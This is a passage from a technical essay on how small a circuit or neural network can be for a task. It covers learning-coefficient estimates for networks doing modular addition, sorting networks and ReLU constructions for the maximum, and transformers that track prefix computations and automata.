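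The network in He et al. first learned to solve the rules it met in training. In a second transition, if there were enough of those rules, it combined what it had learned into a solution that also worked for new ones. In *Paper club: He et al. on modular arithmetic (part I)*, Vaintrob, who used p = 29 as He et al. do, treats the task as a counterpart to the one Nanda and colleagues analyzed. A full table for p = 29 would need 29⁴, or about 707,000, entries, so there is far more to gain from finding a general solution.

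### The learning coefficient

A network can have thousands of parameters but use only a few hundred in its solution, so its parameter count is a poor measure of the solution's size. The learning coefficient is meant to count only the parameters the solution uses. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for models in which different weights can give the same function.

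Suppose training ends at weights w*, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the loss at w*. As ε shrinks towards zero, this volume behaves like

V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ · (−log ε)^(m−1).

The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. The constant c and the whole number m matter much less when ε is small.

In the simplest case there are d parameters, and changing any of them raises the loss in proportion to the square of the change. Each can then move by about √ε before the loss rises by ε, so the volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) and λ = d/2. With ten parameters, making ε a hundred times smaller makes the volume ten billion times smaller. A parameter with no effect on the loss can move freely and adds nothing to λ. If the loss rises only with the fourth power of a change, the parameter can move by about ε^(1/4) and adds 1/4 to λ. Twice λ is an effective number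 of parameters, and it can be a fraction.

The theory also specifies how much these parameters must lower the loss to justify including them. With n training examples, Bayesian learning favors the region of weights with the lowest value of n · loss + λ log n. At n = 2,000, a region with λ higher by 1 is favored only if its total training loss is lower by more than about 7.6.

Picking weights at random would almost never hit the region in question, so nobody measures the volume directly. The estimate instead relies on sampling weights at a temperature T, which means with probability proportional to exp(−u/T), where u is the loss above its value at w*. The volume law says that the amount of weight space at excess loss u is proportional to u^(λ−1). The average excess loss is therefore

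∫ u^λ e^(−u/T) du ÷ ∫ u^(λ−1) e^(−u/T) du = λT,

and dividing it by T gives λ. The sampling method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which is ordinary training with added noise. It works as follows.

1. Train the network and record the final weights w* and their loss.
2. Set T to log(n)/n, the value Watanabe's theory recommends. For 1,000 examples this is about 0.007.
3. Starting from w*, take a small step downhill on a random batch of examples, add random noise of a size that matches T, and pull the weights slightly back towards w*.
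4. Repeat this many times and average the loss along the way.
5. Subtract the loss at w* and divide by T.

With 1,000 examples, an average rise in loss of 0.7 would give an estimate of about 100. The definition applies in the limit as ε approaches zero, but the walk runs at a finite temperature for a finite number of steps. Lakkapragada used 500 steps for modular addition.

Lakkapragada also tested the method on models whose λ is known. For a linear network that passes 100 inputs through r intermediate values, the theory gives λ = r(200 − r)/2. The estimates closely followed the shape of this curve but were about 13 per cent too low. For polynomials, the estimates were also below the expected value, which is half the number of coefficients. Lakkapragada attributes this to the narrow range of inputs, over which different polynomials can look alike.

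### The hackathon experiment

At a Melbourne hackathon in October 2023, Nina Panickssery and Dmitry Vaintrob applied the method to modular addition. They used single-layer networks with about 500 to 8,000 neurons and primes from 23 to 53, and averaged five runs for each prime. They defined the coefficient as 2λ so that it counts parameters directly.

Panickssery and Vaintrob predicted a coefficient of 4p for a network with one Fourier circuit, which matches a count of two coordinates for each of the p inputs and two for each of the p outputs. For networks that generalised, the estimates lay close to a straight line in p, but the slope was about 8. They suggest that a good solution in these networks needs at least two circuits working together. The straight line is better evidence than the slope, because the two common definitions of the coefficient differ by a factor of two. Larger networks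 had slightly higher estimates, but the estimates grew much less than the networks did.

For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on random commutative operations. These are tables of random answers in which swapping a and b doesn't change the answer, so a network can only memorise them. The estimates were higher and grew roughly with the square of the table's side. Up to p = 25, they nearly equalled the number of training examples, 0.8p², apart from a constant offset. At p = 25 the two formulas give 500 for memorising and 200 for adding. The close match with the number of examples is a little puzzling, because many of the 500 examples are swapped pairs and together they contain only about 310 different facts.

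The number of circuits made little difference to the estimated coefficient. At p = 53, the networks learned between four and seven frequencies, yet their estimates differed by only about 10 per cent. Panickssery and Vaintrob's explanation is that the weights that implement each circuit form a separate flat region, and where several such regions cross, the coefficient equals that of a single region. A simpler method, counting the directions in which the loss curves upwards, would give either zero or a number proportional to the number of circuits. They expect the coefficient to be independent of the number of circuits only under moderate weight decay.

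It also means that the coefficient does not measure total size, because seven circuits use more of the network than four. If networks need about log p frequencies, their total size should grow as p log p. The coefficient would not show how this differs from linear growth, and the difference would be hard to see over this range of primes anyway, because p log p stays within about 2 per cent of a straight line between 23 and 53.

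The experiment is also limited to small primes, and for primes above 50 the networks did not train to as low a loss, which makes the estimates noisier. The quadratic fit for random tables gets worse above p = 25, where the networks no longer have enough parameters to memorise the whole table. Panickssery and Vaintrob conjectured that slower and longer training would extend the linear fit to much larger primes, and that a larger network would extend the quadratic fit, but they tested neither.

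Their boldest claim is that, partway through training, the estimated coefficient follows the error on new examples even though it uses only training data. To stop the sampler from drifting towards lower loss, they sampled only in directions at right angles to the gradient. These mid-training estimates have no exact theoretical value to check against, and they depend more on the sampler's settings than estimates for finished networks do. One commenter could not see in the published graph where generalisation begins. The error on new examples turns sharply after about five checkpoints, while the coefficient only rises faster, which the falling training loss alone might explain. Estimates for finished networks are much more reliable and provide most of the experiment's evidence.

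*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (Wang, Hoogland and colleagues, 2025) has since adapted the coefficient to measure individual parts of a two-layer language model as it trains.

### A network as a collection of circuits

In later posts, Vaintrob fit these results into a general framework that treats a network as a collection of circuits that contribute independently to its output. Each circuit has a size and lowers the logarithm of the error by some amount, and both quantities add across circuits. A circuit's learning coefficient is its size divided by its reduction in log error, which is the inverse of its efficiency.

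In modular addition, memorising one answer adds a fixed amount to circuit size and reduces error on only one of the p² inputs, so size divided by error reduction is proportional to p². A Fourier circuit has size proportional to p and reduces error by a similar amount on every input, so its quotient is proportional to p. These are the two growth rates from the hackathon. This also explains why the number of circuits has little effect, since doubling it doubles both size and error reduction and leaves the quotient unchanged.

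Tempering, the method from the prefix task, raises the sampling temperature so that noise disables the least efficient circuits first. In modular addition, the Fourier circuits should outlast the memorised answers. Training instead favours small circuits, even inefficient ones, so networks should memorise answers before they learn the Fourier circuits. The Fourier circuits are all the same size, and Vaintrob says that networks learn them at about the same time.

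Vaintrob writes that his experiment with Panickssery showed this behaviour, with a surprisingly exact fit. But he already knew the growth rates from that experiment when he drew the picture, so they show that it fits existing data, which is weaker support than a successful prediction. The growth rates also came from separate networks, some trained on addition and others on random tables. A stricter test would be to raise the temperature of a single network that contains both kinds of circuit and check whether the estimate jumps from one level to the other at the predicted point.

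The assumption of independent votes is also doubtful for this task. With p = 53, one frequency separates the right answer from the highest-scoring wrong answer by 0.007, and the four frequencies from the earlier example separate them by 1.77. The second gap is about 250 times the first, whereas four independent and equal contributions would make it four times as large. Panickssery and Vaintrob noticed the same thing in their networks, whose loss was much lower than they would have expected from the separate circuits.

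### Why the coefficient is not circuit length

In *Simple versus Short*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet argues against interpreting the learning coefficient as the length of the shortest program for the task. He uses a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, which reads a program from a tape. Murfet gives each symbol of the program a small probability h of being misread. These probabilities correspond to a network's weights, and the loss measures how far the output departs from the correct one.

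For an ordinary symbol, the loss grows as h², and the symbol adds 1/2 to the learning coefficient, like an ordinary parameter. But some programs can recover from a single misreading, for instance by repeating a calculation and taking a majority vote. The loss then grows as h³ or a higher power, and the symbol adds at most 1/3. Two programs of equal length that produce the same outputs can therefore have different coefficients, and a Bayesian learner will prefer the one that corrects its errors.

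Murfet's example involves no neural network, and he notes that nobody yet understands how Bayesian learning relates to ordinary training. Lakkapragada reports in a footnote that, with real networks on a sine-wave fitting task, a wide network that memorised had a lower coefficient than a compact model that generalised. This conflicts with the ranking found for modular addition, but it is only a hint because he did not publish the details.

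### Weight size and compressed size

Varma and colleagues compared circuits by the size of the weights they need to produce a given logit. They used p = 113 and prepared networks that each contained only one kind of circuit. They trained on random answers to get pure memorisers. For pure generalisers, they trained on large datasets and checked that more than 95 per cent of the output came from the trigonometric functions.

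As the dataset grew, the memorisers needed larger weights to reach the same logits, while the generalisers did not. The results varied a lot with the initial weights, and some memorisers were more efficient than some generalisers. Varma and colleagues suspect that the choice of frequencies explains part of this variation, which fits the arithmetic above, where the score of the best wrong answer depends on which frequencies a network combines.

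As they had predicted, the critical dataset size did not depend on the strength of weight decay. They estimated this size at somewhat below 1,500 of the 12,769 possible pairs. The partial form of grokking that should appear near this size was hard to produce. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 examples, at least six clearly showed it at the end of training.

The hackathon formulas give a threshold of the same order of magnitude. If memorising needs one effective parameter per example and addition needs 8p in total, the two parameter counts are equal at about 900 examples for p = 113. The measures and architectures differ, so the closeness may be partly luck.

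DeMoss and colleagues measure a network's complexity by how far it can be compressed. They object to using the size of the weights, because a network whose weights are all 10 is no more complex than one whose weights are all 1. Raw weights compress poorly because they are mostly random noise left over from the start of training, so the researchers first simplify them by rounding them and by replacing matrices with simpler approximations. They look for the coarsest version that changes the training loss by less than ε, and compress it with gzip. The size of the resulting file is an upper limit on the network's complexity at that tolerance. These limits are 30 to 40 times tighter than those from compressing the raw weights.

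The file size rose while networks memorised and fell as they generalised. In networks trained without regularisation, it rose and stayed high, and these networks never generalised. The rise and fall appeared at several values of ε and marked the transition much more clearly than the learning coefficient did in the hackathon. DeMoss and colleagues explain it with the principle of minimum description length, under which the best model minimises the combined length of the model and the data it leaves unexplained. A lookup table does not reduce this total, because it is as long as the answers it replaces.

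The researchers got the most compressible networks with their own training method, which adds noise to the weights and penalises complex matrices. Weight decay alone can keep the weights small, but a network can still store detail in their low-order digits.

Plotting file size against ε gives something close to a size-error curve, measured in bits. But the method only simplifies the weights that training produced. A network with a quite different and shorter solution could exist at any point on the curve without affecting the measured file size.

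## Sorting a list and finding its maximum

Researchers have proved the exact minimum size of a sorting circuit for lists of up to twelve numbers, provided the circuit is built only from comparators. Nobody has proved a minimum size for a network that does modular addition. A *comparator* takes two numbers and puts the smaller on its first output wire and the larger on its second. A *sorting network* is a fixed sequence of comparators that sorts every list of a given length L. It is a circuit because, unlike in quicksort, which positions it compares never depends on earlier results.

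In this section, size means the number of comparators in a sorting network, and the number or width of ReLU layers in a neural network. The sizes are either proved minimums or the sizes of hand-built constructions, except in the final part, which covers trained transformers.

### Sorting with comparators

Five comparators are enough to sort four numbers. Here they sort the list 4, 2, 3, 1.

| Positions compared | List afterwards |
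|---|---|
| Start | 4, 2, 3, 1 |
| 1 and 2 | 2, 4, 3, 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 2, 4, 1, 3 |
| 1 and 3 | 1, 4, 2, 3 |
| 2 and 4 | 1, 3, 2, 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 1, 2, 3, 4 |

Four comparators can't sort every list of four numbers. Each comparator either swaps its two numbers or leaves them alone, so k comparators have at most 2ᵏ patterns of swaps. Each pattern sends every input position to a fixed output position, so it sorts only one input order. Four comparators have at most 16 patterns, which is too few for the 24 possible orders of four numbers.

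A sorting network that sorts every list of 0s and 1s also sorts every list of numbers, a fact called the *zero-one principle*. If a network outputs a larger number x before a smaller number y, it also fails on the list of bits made by replacing every number greater than y with 1 and the rest with 0. The comparators move the bits as they moved the numbers, apart from swaps between equal bits, which don't affect the output, so a 1 comes out before a 0. Checking a network for sixteen numbers therefore requires testing 65,536 lists of bits instead of about 21 trillion orders.

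Bubble sort repeatedly compares neighbouring positions, which takes L(L − 1)/2 comparators. In 1968 Kenneth Batcher published a much smaller design that sorts each half of the list in the same way and then merges the halves. The final merge takes about (L/2) log₂ L comparators, and the merges at all levels together take about L(log₂ L)²/4. The last column of the table gives log₂(L!), the lower bound from counting swap patterns.

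| List length | Bubble sort | Batcher | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| 16 | 120 | 63 | 45 |
| 64 | 2,016 | 543 | 296 |
| 1,024 | 523,776 | 24,063 | 8,770 |

In 1983 Miklós Ajtai, János Komlós and Endre Szemerédi found a sorting network with on the order of L log L comparators, which matches the lower bound up to a constant factor, but the constant is enormous. In a version that Vašek Chvátal analysed in 1992, the depth (the number of rounds of simultaneous comparisons) is about 1,830 log₂ L. Batcher's network has depth log₂ L · (log₂ L + 1)/2, so it is shallower than that version for any list of fewer than 10¹⁰⁰⁰ numbers.

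In *The generalization phase diagram*, Vaintrob writes that algorithms in the style of bubble sort show that sorting L short strings takes on the order of L gates, up to logarithmic factors. Batcher's sorting network proves this bound, but bubble sort gives only L². A comparator for w-bit strings takes a number of gates proportional to w, and Vaintrob assumes that w is constant or grows logarithmically, so the total for Batcher's network is L times a power of log L.

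A proved minimum number of comparators for sorting is not a minimum for circuits in general, as sorting single bits shows. On bits, a comparator is just an AND gate and an OR gate. By the zero-one principle, a comparator network that sorts every list of L bits also sorts any other list of the same length, so it still needs at least log₂(L!) comparators. A general circuit can instead count the 1s and write that many 1s at the end of the output, which takes only order L gates.

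The smallest possible sorting networks for one to twelve numbers have 0, 1, 3, 5, 9, 12, 16, 19, 25, 29, 35 and 39 comparators. Michael Codish and colleagues proved the minimums for nine and ten numbers by computer in 2014, and Jannis Harder proved those for eleven and twelve in 2020. Sorting L numbers takes at least ⌈log₂ L⌉ more comparators than sorting L − 1, so thirteen numbers need at least 43. The smallest known network for thirteen numbers had 45 when Harder published.

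### What a tolerance for error buys

If we define the error as the fraction of input orders that a network fails to sort, we can work out the whole size-error curve for four numbers. A network with k comparators sorts at most 2ᵏ orders, and for each k up to 4, some network reaches this limit. For example, the network above sorts 16 of the 24 orders if we remove its last comparator and swap its two middle outputs.

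| Comparators | Orders sorted, out of 24 | Fraction wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.83 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 16 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 24 | 0 |

In the prefix task, the first entries stored removed the most error, but here the last two comparators remove the most, 8/24 each, while the first removes 1/24. This is largely because the error measure counts a nearly sorted list as completely wrong. If we instead measure the share of pairs that are in the wrong order, a random list has half its pairs wrong on average. A single comparator between the first and last positions lowers this to 31 per cent, a larger reduction than each of the other four comparators would make if they removed the rest in equal parts.

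The zero-one principle also doesn't hold for approximate sorting. The four-comparator network fails on a third of the orders of four different numbers, but on only 2 of the 16 lists of bits. Testing an approximate sorter on bits could therefore greatly underestimate its error rate on numbers.

By the counting argument, a network that leaves some long lists unsorted can't use far fewer comparators than the lower bound for sorting every list. A network that sorts a fraction 1 − δ of the orders needs at least log₂(L!) − log₂(1/(1 − δ)) comparators. Sorting only half the orders lowers the bound by one comparator, and sorting one in a thousand lowers it by about ten.

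Allowing some errors can still reduce the constant factor. *A (Fairly) Simple Circuit That (Usually) Sorts* (Leighton and Plaxton, 1990) constructs a network of depth about 7.44 log₂ L. The fraction of the L! input orders that it fails to sort shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/L. Each round has at most L/2 comparators, so the size is at most about 3.72 L log₂ L. The network becomes shallower than Batcher's at around 15,000 numbers and smaller at around 50,000, if the leading term is accurate at those lengths.

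The network is simpler than the exact one because it starts with an ordinary tournament. After each round, winners play winners and losers play losers, so a number's record of wins and losses gives a good estimate of its rank. Further rounds then correct mistakes among numbers of similar rank. The exact network uses expander graphs, which are sparse patterns of connections that link every part of the list to many others. The failure rate assumes that all orders are equally likely, so someone who knows the network could pick a list it fails to sort.

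### Computing the maximum exactly

A ReLU network can compute the larger of two numbers with one hidden layer of three units:

max(a, b) = ReLU(b) − ReLU(−b) + ReLU(a − b).

The first two terms reproduce b, and the third adds the difference if a is larger. With a fourth unit, ReLU(b − a), the same layer also gives the smaller number, b − ReLU(b − a). Following the gate-by-gate conversion by Kratsios and colleagues, these four units can replace a whole comparator on real numbers. Batcher's design therefore gives an exact neural sorter with on the order of L(log L)² units.

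Finding only the maximum takes fewer units than sorting. A knockout tournament finds the maximum of L numbers with log₂ L hidden layers, rounded up, and a number of units proportional to L. Christoph Hertrich and colleagues conjectured that no network could use fewer layers. In 2026 Egor Bakaev and colleagues disproved this with a network that finds the maximum of five numbers in two hidden layers, where a tournament needs three.

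Rueß, Averkov and colleagues (2026), in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, extended this to twelve numbers. In their networks, the first hidden layer computes maximums of pairs and the second compares sums of these maximums. They looked for a weighted combination of these comparisons that always equals the overall maximum. Since the order of the inputs doesn't affect the maximum, they averaged each comparison over all orders and looked only at sorted lists, where the maximum is the last number. This left a system of linear equations that a computer could solve exactly. For twelve numbers, the solution used 16,536 of about 12.3 million distinct candidate comparisons. Wang and Basu (2026), in *Representing MAX functions using two-hidden-layer ReLU networks*, independently found solutions for five to eight numbers.

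One hidden layer is not enough for three or more numbers, so two is the proved minimum for three to twelve numbers. The equations for thirteen were too large for the available computers. Rueß and colleagues use the small networks as building blocks to handle 72 numbers with three hidden layers and 432 with four, while a tournament handles only 8 and 16. They conjecture that two hidden layers are always enough, and no one has found a continuous piecewise-linear function that needs more.

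These exact solutions need weights that are fractions such as 1/3, which cannot be written as finite decimals. Earlier work proved that, for ten to twelve numbers, two hidden layers are not enough if every weight is a finite decimal such as 0.125. Ordinary binary formats store only finite decimals, so a computer that uses them can only run an approximation of the exact network.

Reducing the number of layers also makes the remaining ones wider. *A Hand-Checkable Proof That Two Hidden ReLU Layers Compute the Maximum* (Myrisiotis, 2026) gives a network for six numbers with hidden layers of 17 and 41 units. The inputs are placed at the corners of a hexagon, and the network combines the maximums over the hexagon's edges and short diagonals. A computer search found the formula, but a reader can check the proof by hand. A three-layer tournament for six numbers uses 9 + 5 + 3 = 17 units, 41 fewer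 than the two-layer network. Both sizes are upper bounds, and the smallest possible widths are unknown. For larger inputs, the second layer in the averaged solutions of Rueß and colleagues can grow factorially, because they were looking for few layers and did not try to limit width.

There are also lower bounds on width. *A Depth Hierarchy for Computing the Maximum in ReLU Networks* (Safran, 2026) proves that a network with two hidden layers needs a layer of roughly L²/8 units to compute the maximum of L numbers exactly. For a thousand numbers, this is about 125,000 units, and nobody knows whether a network with two hidden layers of any width can compute the maximum exactly at that length. For six numbers, the bound is only 2 units. A simpler argument raises it to 6, because if the first layer has fewer units than there are inputs, the inputs can change in some direction without affecting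 the output.

With more layers, Safran's bound gets closer to linear. For h hidden layers, the width must be at least 0.1 · L^(1 + 1/(2ʰ⁻¹ − 1)) if h + 1 is at most log₂ log₂ L. These bounds are for exact computation on the unit cube, where every input lies between 0 and 1, so they do not depend on how likely each input is.

### Approximating the maximum

Safran, Reichman and Valiant (2023), in *How Many Neurons Does it Take to Approximate the Maximum?*, measure the average squared error instead. They show that two hidden layers of width L(L + 1) can bring it below any ε above zero. For inputs that are never negative, the construction computes

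Σᵢ ReLU(xᵢ − α · Σⱼ ReLU(xⱼ − xᵢ)),

where α is a large number. The inner sum penalises xᵢ for every input that exceeds it, and the outer ReLU turns a negative result into zero. For example, take α = 100 and the inputs 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2. The largest input has no penalty and contributes 0.7. The second becomes 0.5 − 100 × 0.2 = −19.5, so it contributes nothing, and neither does the third. The output is exactly right.

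The network fails when the largest inputs are nearly equal. If the second input is 0.699, its penalty is only 0.1, so it contributes 0.599 and the output is 1.299. A larger α makes such failures rarer. The guarantee requires a distribution in which near-ties are rare and the largest input has a finite average square. Uniform random inputs between 0 and 1 qualify, but random bits do not, because when two bits are 1, both contribute and the output is 2, however large α is.

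The smallest width needed barely changes with ε, since one width works for every ε above zero. A smaller error instead requires larger weights, which grow in proportion to 1/ε for uniform inputs, so halving the error takes about one more bit per weight.

A width of order L² is also necessary for networks with two hidden layers. Safran and colleagues prove that with at most L²/5 units per layer, the squared error stays above a fixed power of 1/L, assuming uniform inputs and weights no larger than exponential in L.

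1. Draw a point for each input and connect every pair with a line. This gives about L²/2 lines.
2. For each first-layer unit that compares only two inputs, remove the line between them. At least 0.3L² lines remain, up to a lower-order term.
3. Any graph with more than L²/4 lines contains a triangle. For these three inputs, no first-layer unit compares just two of them.
4. In some region of the cube, the first layer is therefore no help with these three inputs, and the second layer has to find their maximum alone. A single hidden layer of limited width can't do this accurately.

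To find the maximum with one hidden layer, a network must be wider the smaller the permitted error. A network with more than two hidden layers can split the list into groups, find the maximum of each group, and then find the maximum of those. For a list of length L, a width of 20 · L^(4/3) is enough with four hidden layers, and a width of 40L is enough with about 2 log₂ log₂ L layers.

In *The Median is Easier than it Looks*, Dutta, Safran and Valiant (2026) showed that a network with 45 hidden layers, regardless of L, and a width proportional to L can find the median, the maximum or the number at any other rank in a list of L numbers. Its squared error on uniform inputs can be reduced to a floor that shrinks almost exponentially with a power of L.

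The version for the maximum repeatedly discards small inputs. With a million inputs, it finds the largest of a sample of 1,000 and sets everything below that to zero, which leaves about 1,000 candidates. It then does the same with a sample of about 250 of these, which leaves around four. Comparing all pairs in a sample of 1,000 takes about a million units, so the width stays proportional to L. A final step packs the remaining candidates into a short list that the network can sort.

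The main results compare as follows.

| Hidden layers | Exact maximum | Approximate maximum, uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Impossible for three or more numbers | Width must grow as the error falls |
| 2 | Constructed for up to 12 numbers; width at least about L²/8 | Width of order L² is enough and necessary |
| 4 | Constructed for up to 432 numbers | Width 20 · L^(4/3) is enough |
| 45 | Linear width is not enough for very long lists | Width of order L is enough, down to a tiny error |
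| log₂ L | Width of order L is enough | The exact network also works |

The fourth row shows a proved difference between exact and approximate computation, but the difference is in growth rates for extremely long lists. Safran's lower bound for 45 hidden layers applies only to lists of at least 2 to the power 2⁴⁶ numbers. At that minimum length, the bound requires a width of about 1.6L.

Dutta and colleagues also show that two hidden layers of width order L² can approximately sort a whole list. The first layer compares every pair, and the second uses the results to find the number at each rank. Batcher's exact sorter needs many more layers but far fewer units, so allowing error here reduces depth but not size.

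### Transformers trained to sort

None of these constructions comes with a proof that training would find it. For the maximum, Safran and colleagues list whether training would find such a construction as an open question. Networks trained to sort have so far used methods quite different from these constructions.

In *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers*, Urdshals and Urdshals (2025) trained a one-layer transformer to sort lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. The model has two attention heads, which determine which earlier symbols it uses, and no further layers of neurons. The heads and the tables that encode and decode symbols contain about 47,000 weights. The model receives an unsorted list followed by a separator, then outputs the sorted list one number at a time.

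After the trained model outputs a number, each head attends most strongly to slightly larger numbers, and another part of the head copies the attended number to the output. If the list is 8, 3, 5 and the last output was 3, the model attends more to 5 than to 8 and outputs 5. The method resembles selection sort, which repeatedly picks the smallest remaining number. The model doesn't use comparators. Its weights have to encode the order of all the numbers from 0 to 50, so they depend on the range of numbers as well as the length of the list. A parameter count is therefore a poor match for a comparator count.

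Training went through three stages. In roughly the first hundred steps, the loss fell steeply and the learning coefficient rose. Both then levelled off, while the two heads handled overlapping ranges of numbers. In the last stage, the heads divided the numbers between them, so that each copied only certain ranges. The loss fell again, and the learning coefficient also fell before stabilising. The number of parameters stayed the same, but Urdshals and Urdshals consider the model's use of them simpler after the split. The split also appeared without weight decay, though less clearly.

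The spacing of the numbers affected the final solution. In the standard lists, neighbouring numbers in sorted order were 4.7 apart on average. When the researchers trained on lists with an average gap of 2.2, the heads first split the numbers between them, but this division later disappeared. One head took over the copying for all numbers and the other began to counteract it, which the researchers call copy-suppression. Switching off the second head left accuracy unchanged and raised the loss slightly, so that head mainly increased the model's confidence in correct answers.

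This solution had a lower learning coefficient than the split one, but Urdshals and Urdshals measured each model on its own kind of list, so some of the difference may come from the easier data. The model trained on closely spaced numbers also did considerably worse on the standard lists. They treat only the relative order of the coefficients as reliable, because the theory requires the network to be at a minimum of the loss, which training never quite reaches. They trained the standard model from three random starting points and got similar results.

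Even a well-trained sorter was much less accurate in rare situations. Its average loss was 0.58 on one set of number pairs with wide gaps (0.25 per cent of the training data), compared with 0.037 on a common set (28 per cent). Improving the rare cases would hardly have changed the overall average loss, so training only weakly favoured doing so.

No study appears to have measured a full size-error curve for trained sorters, so the learnability gap for sorting is unknown. Urdshals and Urdshals trained sorters with one to four attention heads, but they compared how the task was split between heads and did not look for the smallest model at each level of error. Bagiński and Kolly had already reported in 2023 that one head is enough to sort lists of a fixed length, so the standard two-head model is probably larger than necessary.

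## Running totals and other prefix computations

The transformers that learned to sort were only given lists of one length. A running total is defined for lists of any length, so a network may compute it perfectly at one length and still fail on longer inputs.

Running totals are the simplest example of a *prefix computation*, which takes inputs x₁ to xₙ and an associative operation ∘, meaning that (a ∘ b) ∘ c always equals a ∘ (b ∘ c). It outputs the combined result up to each position, which gives x₁, x₁ ∘ x₂, x₁ ∘ x₂ ∘ x₃ and so on. With addition, the inputs 3, 1, 4, 1 give 3, 4, 8, 9. Despite the similar name, checking a string for marked prefixes is a largely unrelated task, because it has a single answer that depends on an arbitrary list.

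In this section, the size of a circuit is the number of times it applies the operation, and some of the circuit sizes are proven minimums. The size of a neural network is its number of layers or parameters, and these sizes come from hand-built constructions or from training.

### Trading size for depth

Adding eight numbers one at a time takes seven operations, and the depth is also seven because each addition needs the previous result. A parallel circuit needs only three rounds. In the table, "1–4" means the combined result of inputs 1 to 4.

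| Round | Results computed | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 | 4 |
| 2 | 1–3, 1–4, 5–7, 5–8 | 4 |
| 3 | 1–5, 1–6, 1–7, 1–8 | 4 |

For eight inputs, the minimum at depth 3 is twelve operations. Combining all eight inputs in three rounds takes a complete binary tree of seven operations, which also gives the totals up to positions 2 and 4. The totals up to positions 3, 5, 6 and 7 take one more operation each. No partial result can cover more than four inputs after two rounds, so the final operation for the total up to position 7 must combine 1–3 with 4–7 or 1–4 with 5–7. Neither 4–7 nor 5–7 is among the results so far, so a twelfth operation is needed.

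Marc Snir proved in 1986 that the size and depth of such a circuit add up to at least 2n − 2, which is 14 for eight inputs. Eight-input circuits can reach this bound at every depth from 4 to 7.

| Depth | Fewest operations for eight inputs |
|---|---|
| 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 8 |
| 5 | 9 |
| 4 | 10 |
| 3 | 12 |

For longer inputs, reducing the depth still requires only a modest increase in size. In 1980 Richard Ladner and Michael Fischer constructed circuits of the smallest possible depth, log₂ n rounded up, with fewer than 4n operations. For 1,024 inputs, their circuit has depth 10 and 3,487 operations, while the serial method has depth 1,023 and 1,023 operations. Their circuit therefore reduces the depth by a factor of about 100 while using 3.4 times as many operations.

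These results treat the operation as a black box that combines two items at a time. If each layer of a network did the same, a result after L layers could depend on at most 2ᴸ inputs, or 64 inputs for six layers. A network with a fixed number of layers can handle inputs of any length only if a single layer can combine many inputs at once. A transformer's attention can do this for addition, since it can average over all earlier positions in one step. It is less obvious whether attention can do this for other operations.

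### Automata and shortcuts

A *finite automaton* is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time and looks up its next state in a table. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) investigates how few layers a transformer needs to output the automaton's state after every symbol.

Tracking a state that changes with each symbol is a prefix computation if we treat each symbol as a function from states to states, even though each state depends on the one before. For example, suppose someone is walking in a corridor of three squares, where a step into a wall has no effect. "Right" moves a walker on squares 1, 2 and 3 to squares 2, 3 and 3, and "left" moves them to 1, 1 and 2. Doing "right" and then "left" sends the three squares to 1, 2 and 2. Function composition is associative, so a circuit can compose the steps in each half of a long walk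 separately, without needing the starting square, and then compose the two results.

Liu and colleagues used this idea to build a transformer for any automaton and any input length T, with log₂ T layers, rounded up. In the first layer, each position combines its own function with that of the position before it. In the second layer, each position combines its result with the one two places back, in the third with the one four places back, and so on. For eight inputs, this method takes 17 operations instead of 12, but a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so the extra operations add no parameters. Layer width grows roughly with the square of the number of states.

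Many automata need even fewer layers. Running parity takes one layer, because attention can count the 1s so far and the neurons after it can convert the count to odd or even. Tracking a walker's position in a corridor of any length takes two. The network finds the last time the walker was at a wall and adds up the steps since then. In a trained four-layer network, some attention heads averaged over all the steps and others concentrated on the most recent visit to a wall.

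For all *solvable* automata, it is enough to have a fixed number of layers that depends on the number of states but not on the input length T. The Krohn–Rhodes theorem breaks these automata down into counters that wrap round and memory units that store a value until something overwrites it. The width can grow exponentially with the number of states, and part of it grows in proportion to T because the standard neurons need a separate unit for each count they convert.

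An automaton that keeps track of five cups while someone shuffles them is not solvable, though one that tracks four cups is. Liu and colleagues show that no transformer with a constant number of layers, a width polynomial in T and about log T bits of precision can track five cups over long inputs, unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal. TC⁰ is the class of problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if each gate can take a majority vote over any number of inputs, and NC¹ is the class that circuits of two-input gates can solve in logarithmic depth. Most specialists expect the classes to differ, but nobody has proved it.

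Yuan and colleagues give multi-digit addition as an example of a task a constant-depth transformer can't compute. This conflicts with the theorem for solvable automata, because the carry in addition is a stored bit that each pair of digits sets, clears or leaves alone.

### What training found

Liu and colleagues tested whether training finds such shortcuts by training transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata. The inputs were random strings of 100 symbols, and there are far too many such strings to memorise. During training, the network received the correct state at every position. Given enough layers, the best of 20 runs for each automaton got more than 99 per cent of states right on new strings of the same length. The table shows some examples. An even shuffle is one that an even number of swaps can produce.

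| What the network tracks | Constant depth possible? | Fewest layers for 99 per cent (best run) | Median accuracy at that depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in a nine-square corridor | Yes | 2 | 100 |
| Running total modulo 5 | Yes | 2 | 62.7 |
| Even shuffles of four cups | Yes | 10 | 74.1 |
| Even shuffles of five cups | Probably not | 7 | 77.2 |
| All shuffles of four cups | Yes | 13 | 91.0 |
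| All shuffles of five cups | Probably not | 13 | 91.2 |

The number of layers networks needed doesn't follow the theoretical division. They needed fewer layers for even shuffles of five cups than for even shuffles of four, although only the four-cup task has a constant-depth solution. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger automaton may be easier to learn because its states carry more information about each step. Seven layers are enough for the general logarithmic method at length 100, so an experiment at this length can't show whether a network found a constant-depth solution.

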